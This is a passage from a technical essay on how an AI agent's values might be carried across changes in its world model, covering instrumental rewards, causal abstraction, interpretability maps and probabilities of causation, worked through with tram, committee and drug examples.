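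Her solution is to assign rewards to instrumental states rather than to the labels of states in a model. An instrumental state lists the probabilities of all future observations under every way the agent might act. If no course of action could distinguish two instrumental states, even statistically, they are the same state.

Any model with the same actions and observations can use such a reward. Suppose a model T has a hidden state s. The agent imagines starting in s and calculates how the world would respond to everything it might do. This gives an instrumental state, I_T(s). If R is a reward function on instrumental states, then the reward of s is R(I_T(s)). A classical model and a quantum model have different hidden states, but the agent can do this calculation with both. Kosoy says this avoids de Blanc's problem, because the reward is automatically defined in every ontology.

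### Two definitions of an instrumental reward

Kosoy gives two definitions of an instrumental reward function and proves that they are equivalent. The first requires R to be continuous and affine. Affine means that for any instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p,

R(pμ + (1−p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1−p)R(ν).

The mixture on the left is the state that responds like μ with probability p and otherwise like ν. No experiment can distinguish it from a lottery between μ and ν. In standard utility theory, a lottery's value is the average value of its prizes, so the mixture must have that value too. Otherwise the reward would again depend on something unobservable.

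The second definition uses an experiment. The agent follows a policy that is certain to stop eventually, and a function r scores the record of what happened. The reward of a state is the average score the experiment would get if it started there:

R(μ) = E[r(record of the experiment started in μ)].

For the tram, the experiment could be to pull the lever and score 1 if the tram stops and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then 1 after a green light and 0 after a red one.

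By Kosoy's theorem, every experiment of this kind with bounded scores defines a continuous affine reward, and every continuous affine reward corresponds to some experiment. The agent can care about an experiment's result without running it. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening the box's shutter lets the agent see the metal but makes the machinery ruin the shape. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn what each lever does, but it must usually leave the shutter closed to have paperclips most of the time.

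### Values that no experiment can measure

The affine condition rules out some values that seem sensible. Kosoy notes that with two actions and two observations, the possible one-step states form a square. Each axis gives the probability of a particular observation under one action.

Suppose the operator of a tram has a single chance to pull the lever before an obstacle. The tram will either crash or stay safe, and nothing will later reveal what the other choice would have done. If the outcomes are certain, there are four possible states, one at each corner of the square:

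| | If the operator pulls | If the operator doesn't pull | Does the choice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Safe | Crash | Yes |
| State 2 | Crash | Safe | Yes |
| State 3 | Safe | Safe | No |
| State 4 | Crash | Crash | No |

Suppose an agent assigns value 1 to states where the operator's choice matters and 0 to the others. An even mixture of states 1 and 2 gives a 50 percent chance of a crash whatever the operator does, and so does an even mixture of states 3 and 4. Both mixtures are the same instrumental state, at the centre of the square. The affine condition would give that state a value of 1 based on the first mixture and 0 based on the second, so no instrumental reward can express this preference.

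The operator can't both pull and not pull, so an experiment can measure how often each action leads to a crash, but not what would happen under both actions in the same case. People often ask about this when they assign responsibility. After the tram crashes, they want to know whether a different choice would have saved it.

### Starting from an old utility function

An instrumental reward is defined in every ontology, but an agent's existing values may not be instrumental rewards. Kosoy acknowledges that it would be useful to extend a reward defined in one ontology to all instrumental states.

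The tram shows why this is hard. Suppose the agent's old model includes only brakes that always work, worth 1, and brakes that never work, worth 0. Its new model includes a faulty brake that works on half of all pulls, at random. This isn't a mixture of the two old states. In an even mixture, two pulls in a row would both work with probability 1/2, because the brake either always works or never works. With the faulty brake, that probability is 1/4.

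The affine condition therefore doesn't determine the faulty brake's value. One experiment is to pull the brake once and score 1 if the tram stops. Another is to pull it twice and score 1 only if the tram stops both times. Both experiments give the old brakes their old values, but the faulty brake gets 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

Kosoy suggests choosing the extension that is smallest by some mathematical measure, or the one with the shortest program. There is usually more than one smallest extension, and which program is shortest depends on the programming language. She doesn't know whether de Blanc's method produces a valid instrumental reward, and sees no reason why it should. The states are canonical, but an agent that moves old values into them may still have to make an arbitrary choice, as de Blanc's agent did when it split the middle square of its corridor.

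### Who disconnected the brake?

Values about responsibility are a harder test. Suppose the agent saw someone disconnect the brake, Ann in one history and Ben in the other. If Ann would admit it when asked, the question would get different answers in the two cases, so the transducer distinguishes the histories even if nobody ever asks. The same is true if she wrote it in a diary that someone could read.

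But suppose no future action could reveal who did it. Neither person will ever admit it or behave differently, and there are no marks on the brake. As with the lapsed promises, the transducer then merges the two histories into the same instrumental state μ, and R(μ) is a single number. An agent that wants to compensate Ben if Ann did it, but not if Ben did it himself, can't express this preference.

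Treating actions as inputs doesn't remove the incentive to forge records, because a reward can still depend on what an investigation would find. This problem matters less for the brake, because the most direct way to make a lever test succeed is to reconnect the lever.

Instrumental states can also fail to distinguish facts about the future. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. Suppose that after its destruction the robot receives a "dead" observation forever. Every possible future after its death is then the same instrumental state, with the same reward, whether or not the person survives, so the robot can't prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't.

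One could keep the histories apart by counting reward as part of how a state behaves. Zhang and colleagues use a definition of bisimulation under which two states can merge only if they have equal rewards. In their example, a dishwashing robot can ignore the kitchen wallpaper because it doesn't affect the task. If the reward depended on who disconnected the brake, the definition would keep Ann's and Ben's histories apart. But someone would first have to specify that reward in the new model, which is what value translation was supposed to do.

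### Remembering the history

Kosoy also considers what she calls semi-instrumental rewards, R(h, μ), which depend on both the observed history h and the current instrumental state μ. They must still be continuous and affine in μ, but they can depend on h in any way. The agent saw who disconnected the brake, so R can assign different values to the two histories even though μ is the same in both.

The first drawback is that an agent must remember its whole history to estimate a semi-instrumental reward by experiment. If it forgets, it may never be able to estimate the reward again. Part of the transducer's appeal was that an agent could discard its history.

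These rewards are also too permissive. Kosoy points out that for any policy, some semi-instrumental reward makes it optimal. For example, the reward could be 1 as long as every past action matched the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent that bumps into walls all day could then count as pursuing its goals perfectly. For this reason, Kosoy prefers purely instrumental rewards as a model of goal-directed behaviour. The objection is weaker here, because the agent already has values and its reward function doesn't have to be evidence of its intelligence. But it still shows that if rewards can depend on history in any way, there is almost no limit on what the translated values could be.

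The agent also has to interpret the history, which consists of actions and observations, such as camera images. It relies on a world model to decide which images show Ann disconnecting a brake, so if it replaces that model, it may have to translate "Ann disconnected the brake" again. The history is useful only for events that left some evidence in it. If the agent saw only a red light, it can't determine who was responsible by remembering the light.

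### Reasoning backwards

Rosas and colleagues suggest a different way to recover the past, using retrodictive models that run backwards from outcomes rather than forward from the current state, as models usually do. Someone testing an AI agent can use them to look for the origins of a bad outcome. A retrodictive belief assigns a probability to each starting state, given everything that happened afterwards.

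Suppose Ann and Ben were equally likely to have disconnected the brake. The agent then finds a glove that Ann would have left with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ann did it is now 0.8. If someone destroys the glove and no other evidence remains, the transducer merges the histories, but the retrodictive belief stays at 0.8.

The agent doesn't need to store the whole history for this. Rosas and colleagues give a rule for updating a table of the joint probability of each starting state and each current state, which has n² entries for n hidden states. Summing over the starting states gives the agent's beliefs about the present, and summing over the current states gives its beliefs about the start. The table covers only one starting time, so an agent that cares about events at several times would need to store more.

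The larger problem is that the target is no longer canonical. A retrodictive belief is about the hidden states of a particular model, and "Ann did it" must be one of them. If the agent has already merged the states that respond alike, it has no separate state for "Ann did it" and can't assign it a probability. Two agents can also start with different probabilities for "Ann did it", such as 0.5 and 0.9, and without the glove or any other evidence, no experiment would make them agree.

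A model is reversible, meaning it can be run backwards step by step, only if the previous state, given the next one, depends only on the action taken between them and not on actions at other times. The model of the robot with the deck of cards doesn't meet this condition because the robot can shuffle. If the robot could instead move the bottom card to the top, the model would be reversible. Retrodictive beliefs are available even when a model isn't reversible, but they may not reproduce the original interface, so they can't simply replace the agent's forward-looking states.

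Rosas and colleagues also describe a retrodictive model, which they call "Sunef the prophet" after Borges's character Funes, who could forget nothing. It exists for every interface in which outcomes don't depend on future actions. Its starting state already contains the outcome of every possible sequence of actions, so it does determine whether the tram operator's choice mattered. If a crash has probability 1/2 under each action, the model draws the two outcomes independently, and the choice matters with probability 1/2. But the independence is part of the construction. Another model with the same interface could make that probability 0 or 1, and no experiment could show which model was right.

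### When an input is an intervention

The examples so far treat an input as something the agent sets from outside. But the transducer is defined by ordinary conditional probabilities, P(outputs | inputs, history), which match the results of intervening only if the inputs share no hidden cause with the system.

Suppose the light on the tram is broken, and an observer sees only whether the operator pulls the lever and whether the tram stops. The operator can feel through the floor whether the brake is connected and pulls the lever only when it is. In the observer's records, every pull stops the tram, so P(stop | pull) = 1. But half of all trams have a disconnected brake, so P(stop | do(pull)) = 0.5. The two probabilities differ because the condition of the brake affects both the operator's choice and the result.

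Rosas and colleagues rule this out by assuming, in their proof of how beliefs update, that actions depend on the history but not on hidden states. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that chooses its actions using only what it has recorded, and an agent can make sure it holds by tossing a coin to choose its actions. It is less reasonable when the inputs are other people's actions, because people often act on things the agent hasn't seen.

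The matching votes show how the result can mislead. If we treat Ann's vote as the input and Ben's as the output, the records give a transducer in which Ben's vote always equals Ann's. That is right only if Ben copied her. We could swap the input and output and get an equally simple transducer. Barnett and Crutchfield suggest choosing between possible inputs and outputs by a principle such as simplicity, or by prior knowledge. Simplicity doesn't help here, so we need to know something about what causes what.

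### Who supplies the inputs

Even when a transducer has the right inputs, it doesn't model where they come from. The tram responds the same way whether the operator pulls the lever, a passenger's coat catches on it, or a machine pulls it at random. Rosas and colleagues designed their interface to make no assumptions about the agent, so that one simulated world could test any agent. But someone who wants to know who is responsible for stopping the tram also needs to know what moved the lever.

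We could label the inputs "Ann pulls" and "Ben pulls". If the tram responds the same way to both, the transducer merges the two histories afterwards. Labelling the inputs this way also assumes that someone has already decided which movements of the lever count as Ann's actions.

Barnett and Crutchfield suggest modelling an agent and its environment as two transducers, each taking the other's outputs as inputs. The operator would then have states too, and the agent could ask how the operator responds to a red light or a shouted warning. This is a better basis for judging responsibility because it describes what the operator would have done in other circumstances. But if the light and the lever are the only signals we include, an operator who always pulls the lever at a red light has the same transducer as a relay wired to the light, so we still can't tell a person from a relay.

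## The view that causal abstraction should carry the values across

A transducer records how a system responds to its inputs and discards the variables inside it. An agent could instead keep those variables and look for a map from its new causal model to its old one that preserves the effects of interventions. Intervening in the new model and translating the result would then give the same outcome as making the matching intervention in the old model. If such a map exists, the old model is a causal abstraction of the new one, and the agent can use the map to restate its values in terms of the new model. This assumes that the new model is more detailed, as when an agent that knows about temperature learns about molecules.

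Some ways of merging variables don't preserve cause and effect. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Researchers once put patients on different diets to learn how total cholesterol affects heart disease, and their results conflicted. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the risk, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect.

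### Two routes to the same result

Rubenstein and colleagues use two maps to define an exact transformation from a detailed model with variables X to a coarse model with variables Y.

- *The state map, τ,* turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one.
- *The intervention map, ω,* turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one.

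The transformation is exact if, for every permitted intervention i and every coarse state y,

P(τ(X) = y | do(i)) = P(Y = y | do(ω(i))).

On the left, the agent intervenes in the detailed model and then abstracts the result. On the right, it abstracts the intervention and then carries it out in the coarse model. Both routes must give the same probabilities.

Suppose an agent's old model of a committee has three variables: whether someone sends a leaflet, the number of yes votes, and whether the motion passes. Its new model replaces the number of yes votes with the separate votes of Ann and Ben. Someone sends the leaflet half the time. Each voter independently votes yes with probability 0.8 after a leaflet and 0.5 without one, and the motion needs both yes votes to pass. The state map adds up the yes votes and leaves the other two variables unchanged.

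If the agent sends the leaflet in the new model, both people vote yes with probability 0.64, exactly one does with probability 0.32, and neither does with probability 0.04. For the transformation to be exact, sending the leaflet in the old model must give two, one and zero yes votes with the same probabilities.

Forcing Ann to vote yes and Ben to vote no corresponds to forcing the number of yes votes to be one. Forcing only Ann to vote yes has no counterpart, because the number of yes votes could still be one or two, and no intervention in the old model has that effect. The agent must leave this intervention off the list of permitted ones, though how to choose that list is a separate problem.

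Rubenstein and colleagues place two conditions on the intervention map. Every coarse intervention must have at least one detailed counterpart, so that someone could in principle carry it out. The map must also preserve order. If one detailed intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its coarse counterpart must equal or extend the other's.

To show why order matters, they describe two variables that always sum to zero. Without the condition, doing nothing in the detailed model could correspond to forcing the sum to zero in the coarse one. The probabilities would match, but the coarse model would represent an event that nobody interfered with as the result of interference, which would be a serious mistake for an agent that cares about responsibility.

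### Expected utility under the map

Let U be the agent's utility function on the old, coarse model. The agent can pull it back along the state map by giving each detailed state x the utility U(τ(x)). Under any permitted intervention i, the expected utility in the new model is

E[U(τ(X)) | do(i)] = Σ U(y) P(τ(X) = y | do(i)),

where the sum runs over coarse states y. This step only groups detailed states that map to the same coarse state. Exactness lets us replace each probability with its counterpart in the old model:

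Σ U(y) P(Y = y | do(ω(i))) = E[U(Y) | do(ω(i))].

The two models therefore assign the same expected utility to corresponding interventions, and the agent ranks its permitted options as it did before. Conversely, if the expected utilities agree for every utility function on the old model, the transformation must be exact, because the expected utility of a function that is 1 on a single state and 0 elsewhere is the probability of that state.

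Suppose the agent values passing the motion at 10 and sending a leaflet at −2. Both models then give the following results.

| Intervention in the new model | Intervention in the old model | Chance the motion passes | Expected utility in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Do nothing | 0.445 | 3.45 |
| Send the leaflet | Send the leaflet | 0.64 | 4.4 |
| Withhold the leaflet | Withhold the leaflet | 0.25 | 2.5 |
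| Force Ann to vote yes and Ben no | Force one yes vote | 0 | −1 |
| Force both to vote yes | Force two yes votes | 1 | 9 |

The agent can also evaluate forcing only Ann to vote yes, which has an expected utility of 5.5 in the new model. The old model has no corresponding figure, so nothing guarantees that 5.5 reflects the agent's old values.

De Blanc's translated utility function has the same form, U∘φ, but his search minimises a mismatch that may never reach zero. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation. An agent that changes models twice therefore gets the same values as one that uses the combined map, although an agent that goes straight to the final model could choose a different map.

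If the two routes only nearly agree, the agent can bound the difference in expected utility. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, measure the error of an abstraction by the largest distance between the results of the two routes. If distance is defined as the largest difference in the probability of any event, the expected utilities differ by at most that distance times the range of the utility function. In the committee example, utility ranges from −2 to 10, so an error of 0.01 changes expected utility by at most 0.12.

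Schooltink and Zennaro also let several detailed models map to different parts of one coarse model. In their example, one research group has modelled how hunting affects deer and squirrels, and another has modelled how wolves and eagles affect them. An agent that learns the details of only part of its world could translate its values for that part and keep its old model for the rest.

The pull-back cannot create distinctions that the old model lacked. It gives the same value to "Ann yes, Ben no" as to "Ann no, Ben yes", because both count as one yes vote in the old model. It concerns the probabilities of outcomes, and leaves open whether an abstraction preserves the cause of a particular outcome.

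### Abstractions that are too easy

Checking for exactness can reveal a difference between models that passive prediction misses. Suppose Ben copies Ann in the agent's old model, while both follow a third person in its new model. The state map keeps the two votes and drops the third person. If "do nothing" is the only permitted intervention, the transformation is exact. If the agent also permits forcing Ann to vote 1, and pairs this with the same intervention in the old model, exactness fails because Ben's vote then follows hers only in the old model.

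The definition doesn't require that pairing, however. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) compare a model in which one variable copies another with a model in which the two are independent. In our voting example, they allow interventions that force Ann's vote in the copying model and interventions that force both votes to the same value in the independent one. Each model then counts as a transformation of the other. The intervention map pairs Ben's decision to copy Ann with an outsider's control of both votes, two situations that anyone assigning responsibility would treat very differently.

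They also show that any two models, however unrelated, can be exact transformations of each other if the only intervention is "do nothing" and the background conditions are fixed. To prevent this, they require that the models agree under every setting of the background conditions, not just on average, and that the state map determine the intervention map.

The rule for finding a detailed intervention's counterpart applies τ to every detailed state consistent with that intervention. If the result is exactly the set of states consistent with some coarse intervention, that coarse intervention is the counterpart. Otherwise there isn't one. In the committee example, the rule pairs "Ann yes, Ben no" with "one yes vote" and gives no counterpart for forcing only Ann's vote. In the copying example, the state map leaves both votes unchanged, so forcing Ann's vote in one model has to correspond to forcing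 it in the other, which rules out the false match.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if every intervention on the coarse model has a detailed counterpart, and if the models agree under every detailed intervention that the rule can translate. An agent with a strong abstraction doesn't need to choose which interventions to permit.

Some useful concepts fail this test. An object's mass, velocity and height determine its kinetic and potential energy. If someone fixes only the mass, every combination of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height. The rule therefore treats fixing the mass as doing nothing to the energies. But if the velocity and height stay the same, doubling the mass doubles both energies, so the two models give different energies. The abstraction works if the agent permits only "do nothing" and interventions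 that set all three variables at once.

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable depends on its own separate group of detailed variables. The committee example is constructive because Ann's and Ben's votes form one group, and the leaflet and the result each form a group of their own. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, given some minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive.

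Constructive abstraction is especially relevant to values about people. If the new model describes Ann and Ben as collections of cells, a constructive abstraction that keeps them as separate variables assigns each person a separate set of cells. The agent can then intervene on Ann without also changing part of Ben.

### Many abstractions can pass

Predictive states and transducer states are built from a system's behaviour, and the result is unique. Causal abstraction instead tests a proposed pair of models and a map between them, and many proposals can pass. At one extreme, every model is an exact transformation of itself. At the other, a model with a single state is an exact transformation of every model. An agent that used the single-state model would have to value everything equally.

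There are many options in between. The agent could drop the number of yes votes from its old committee model and keep only the leaflet and the result, if it never needs to intervene on the votes. Both versions pass, but only the one that includes the vote count can represent a preference for a unanimous vote over a split one. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among exact transformations.

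The choice of coarse model can also change the causal relations. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes two coarse models that are exact transformations of the same detailed model under the same state map, but one contains a causal link that the other lacks. This can happen when few interventions are permitted, because the coarse model then has to match the detailed one in fewer cases.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there may be several maps between two fixed models. Suppose that in both the old and the new model, Ann and Ben follow a third person. One map matches Ann with Ann and Ben with Ben, and another swaps them. Both are exact. If the agent wants Ann to vote 1, the first map gives an expected utility of 1 to forcing Ann's vote to 1 in the new model, while the swapped map gives it 0.5. The swapped map pairs that intervention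 with forcing Ben's vote in the old model, so the pull-back guarantee holds for both maps and can't be used to determine which person in the new model is Ann.

Extra assumptions can narrow the choice. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) learn a coarse model from detailed measurements instead of testing one that an expert proposes. They assume that the detailed variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors. They also assume that each factor is influenced by some detailed variables that influence no other factor, and that it influences some that no other factor influences. The coarse model is then unique up to simple changes in how its factors are expressed. This comes close to a canonical target, but only for systems with this structure.

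### Abstractions that lose causal information

An agent may want to merge cases even though they have different effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) describes an insurance market with two cheap plans and an expensive one. The insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under the first cheap plan, 0.1 under the second and 0.9 under the expensive plan. A data scientist who records only "cheap" or "expensive" can't say what happens when someone gets a cheap plan.

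Xia and Bareinboim solve this by treating the coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed ones. In the example, suppose customers get the two cheap plans in each company's usual proportions. One company sells the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, and the other company does the reverse. Giving someone a cheap plan then leads to approval with probability 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second, or 0.5 on average if each company is equally likely.

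The coarse model is correct about this random intervention. But if an agent values an approved claim at 1 and can choose a particular plan, the figure of 0.5 is wrong for both cheap plans. The coarse model also makes the company seem to affect the decision on the claim directly, because the company still matters after we fix "cheap", whereas in the detailed model it makes no difference once the plan is fixed. Someone could then wrongly accuse the company of treating its customers' claims unfairly.

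A coarse model can match a detailed one on some causal questions but not others. Xia and Bareinboim describe earlier work that requires consistency only for chosen queries, such as the effect of one variable on another. This may be enough for an agent whose values depend on only a few queries, but the agent has to know which queries those are before it can choose an abstraction.

### Old questions and new codings

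*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) bases a general theory on queries. It treats a causal model as components that can be wired together, and a query as a question about the resulting model. In an upward abstraction, the agent starts with a specific intervention on the detailed model and finds its coarse counterpart, as in an exact transformation. In a downward abstraction, the agent starts with a coarse query and finds a detailed one that answers it. Downward abstraction suits value translation because the agent already has questions in its old terms, such as "What if there were two yes votes?", and needs to ask them in the new model.

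They also define a stronger notion that applies to individual mechanisms, requiring each equation in the coarse model to correspond to a particular arrangement of equations in the detailed one. In the committee example, the old equation for the number of yes votes corresponds to Ann's and Ben's equations followed by addition. This would help an agent that cares how people make decisions as well as what they decide. But Lorenz and Tull see no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

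Two agents may also learn the same concepts but encode them differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study representations in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. They find that an agent can recode the contents of each block in any reversible way and then rearrange the coordinates while preserving every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, as long as it keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other reversible recoding breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

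Their example of a harmful recoding uses two binary variables, say Ann's and Ben's votes. The new code records Ben's vote and whether the two votes differ. This loses no information, and the transformation is still exact if we translate the interventions too. But forcing Ann to vote 0 now means setting the "differ" coordinate equal to Ben's vote, whatever that is. Ann's vote no longer has its own coordinate, so the agent can't fix it by setting one coordinate to a constant.

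In a small experiment with simulated data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between independently trained models by fitting a map for each block. The maps approximately preserved the intended effects. An agent could use such maps to move values between codings if it already knew which blocks corresponded to which concepts.

### Maps that do all the work

The most serious objection to causal abstraction is that, with a flexible enough map, researchers can find almost any structure in almost any system. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by copying part of its internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another, then checking whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Since a concept may be spread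 over many neurons, they first apply a reversible map to the activity and copy some of the resulting coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues show that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task. They assume there are countably many possible inputs, that the activity in each layer identifies the input, and that each layer can lead to any output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Because the activity identifies the input, the map can work like a lookup table that matches what the algorithm would do with activity that produces the right output.

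Their experiments showed the same problem. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to predict the recipient, "Juana". With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. It also matched small trained models that couldn't do the task.

A successful pull-back may therefore be weak evidence that the new model contains what the agent values. An agent that cares whether Ben copied Ann could find "copying" in a new model that contains no copying, because the map itself calculates what copying would have done. The expected utilities would agree, even though the value would refer to the map rather than the world.

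### Restricting the maps

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps became more successful during training, roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible map succeeded from the start. They think this intuitively favours linear maps but can't justify the preference formally. A linear map will also miss any concept the network encodes non-linearly.

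*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) links the choice of maps to which operations on the detailed system can count as evidence for an abstraction. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to encode a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. If that pattern holds, allowing only linear maps would lose little for language models, but the pattern gives no reason to expect linear codes in other world models.

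Another reply is to test the map on cases it was not fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the flexible map failed on the new names. Such a test favours maps that generalise, but it doesn't exclude every spurious map, since in other experiments their flexible maps worked on unseen data.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead. The researchers trained a map to make a language model's verbs depend on the gender of the subject, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow it. But one direction in the model's activity separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can join the two, so that copying a subject's gender also changes the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result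 a parasite feature, and prove that such features also exist for rotations, under stricter conditions.

They found a less obvious example in a model that adds two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one. Copying "no carry" into the sum of 27 and 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and with a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, it usually did. Yet removing the two dimensions that the map used only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on the feature to add, even though the feature can control the answer. They caution that it isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

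An agent could make the same mistake about responsibility. Suppose its new model contains a record of Ben's promise to copy Ann and a separate variable that controls his vote. A map that joins them would make the promise appear to cause the vote, even if Ben had forgotten it. To detect the mistake, the agent has to check whether the promise affects the vote when the new model runs without the map.

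It should also test the variables that the map leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations of ten simulated systems, including deliberately broken explanations. Only causal scores reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when they included interventions on the omitted variables.

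In the committee example, suppose an agent permits only "do nothing" and interventions on Ben's vote. The model in which Ben copies Ann is then an exact transformation of the one in which both follow a third person. Forcing the third person's vote changes both of the other votes, which reveals what the map omitted. But the same test would also reject a map that deliberately treats the third person as background, so the agent still has to decide whether that intervention should count.

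## The view that responsibility needs more than interventions

Causal abstraction compares models by the effects of interventions, whereas a judgment of responsibility is about something that has already happened. If a patient takes a drug and dies, her family wants to know whether the drug killed her, and that depends on what would have happened to her without it. Two models can predict the same effects for every intervention on the drug and still differ on this. When values about responsibility are translated, the target model may therefore have to keep counterfactuals too, and enough detail to show how each outcome came about.

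### Two drugs with the same trial results

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a patient gets a drug. Let X be 1 if she gets it and Y be 1 if she dies. Half of all patients carry a gene that nobody can test for, and U is 1 if she carries it. X and U are independent. In one causal model, the drug is inert and the gene is fatal, so Y = U. In another, the drug saves patients who carry the gene and kills those who don't, so a patient dies if exactly one of X and U is 1 (Y = X xor U).

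| | Inert drug | Two-edged drug |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier who gets the drug | Dies | Lives |
| Carrier who doesn't | Dies | Dies |
| Non-carrier who gets the drug | Lives | Dies |
| Non-carrier who doesn't | Lives | Lives |

In a trial of either drug, half the patients who took it would die, and so would half of those who didn't, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5. Observing patients without intervening doesn't distinguish the models either, because each combination of X and Y has probability 1/4 in both. Nor does forcing Y, since Y never affects X.

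Suppose a patient got the drug and died. If the drug is inert, she carried the gene and would have died anyway. If it is two-edged, she didn't carry the gene and would have lived without the drug. Her doctor either made no difference or killed her, and no intervention on X and Y can show which. The same gap kept the tram operator's agent from valuing choices that matter. It differs from the problem of past facts that leave no trace, because here the agent can have a perfect record of the treatment and the death and still not know whether the drug killed her.

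A test for the gene would let researchers tell the two drugs apart. In a trial on carriers alone, the two-edged drug would save everyone and the inert drug would save no one. Interventions are insufficient only relative to a given list of variables, and adding variables may make them sufficient.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, ask how much data can reveal about such a case. They define the probability of necessity, PN, as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred:

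PN = P(Y would have been 0 had X been 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

Suppose we sort patients by how they would fare with and without the drug. Doomed patients die either way and immune patients live either way. Harmed patients die only if they get the drug, and helped patients die only if they don't. Let d₁ be the death rate with the drug in a randomised trial and d₀ the death rate without it. Then

d₁ = doomed + harmed, and d₀ = doomed + helped.

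The patients who die with the drug are the doomed and the harmed, so PN is the harmed share of d₁. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the harmed share of all patients is at least d₁ − d₀. It can't exceed d₁, and it can't exceed 1 − d₀ either, because harmed patients live without the drug. This gives Tian and Pearl's bounds for the case without confounding, in which no hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome:

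max(0, d₁ − d₀) / d₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(d₁, 1 − d₀) / d₁.

When both death rates are 0.5, the bounds on PN are 0 and 1. The inert drug has a PN of 0 and the two-edged drug has a PN of 1, so the trial provides no information about whether the drug killed this patient. Tian and Pearl prove that tightening the bounds requires further assumptions.

One such assumption is that the drug never saves anyone. Then the helped group is empty, PN equals its lower bound, and the drug in our example must be inert. But this assumption is about how the same patient would respond to each treatment. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classes the size of the corresponding group as something researchers can only assume, because no trial can measure it.

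The bounds are often much narrower. If 99 percent of patients die with a drug and 1 percent die without it, PN is at least about 0.99, and most people would readily blame the drug.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the kind of gap seen with the two drugs exists for almost every causal model. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns the levels of observation, intervention and counterfactual. The counterfactual level of a model M "collapses" to the interventional level if every model that matches M on all interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals. Someone who knew the result of every experiment could then work out every counterfactual.

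The theorem is that the models for which this happens have measure zero. If we treat models that agree on all counterfactuals as a single point and pick a point at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of picking one that collapses is zero. The probability of picking one that lets us work out interventions from observations is also zero.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that fully deterministic models are an exception, because they all collapse. If all patients die with a drug and none die without it, there is only one way to combine the two results, and PN is 1. Machines are often nearly deterministic. A measure-zero result also doesn't show how large the gap is, and in the example with death rates of 99 and 1 percent the gap is tiny. For values about responsibility, the theorem matters most where outcomes depend heavily on factors outside the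 model, as in medicine.

Researchers can also rule out some of the rival models by assumption. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal structure can tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds. An agent that relies on this knowledge has to carry it into its new world model along with the trial results.

### Two rock throwers

The probability of necessity rests on the "but-for" test that lawyers use, under which an event caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test can fail even when nothing is uncertain. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say she broke it.

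Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaces the test with three conditions. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The event and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change the event, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions. Otherwise throwing a rock and sneezing would count as a cause of the broken bottle.

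If the set in the second condition is empty, the definition is the but-for test. Earlier versions let the other variables take values they never had, and needed an extra condition to keep Billy from counting as a cause.

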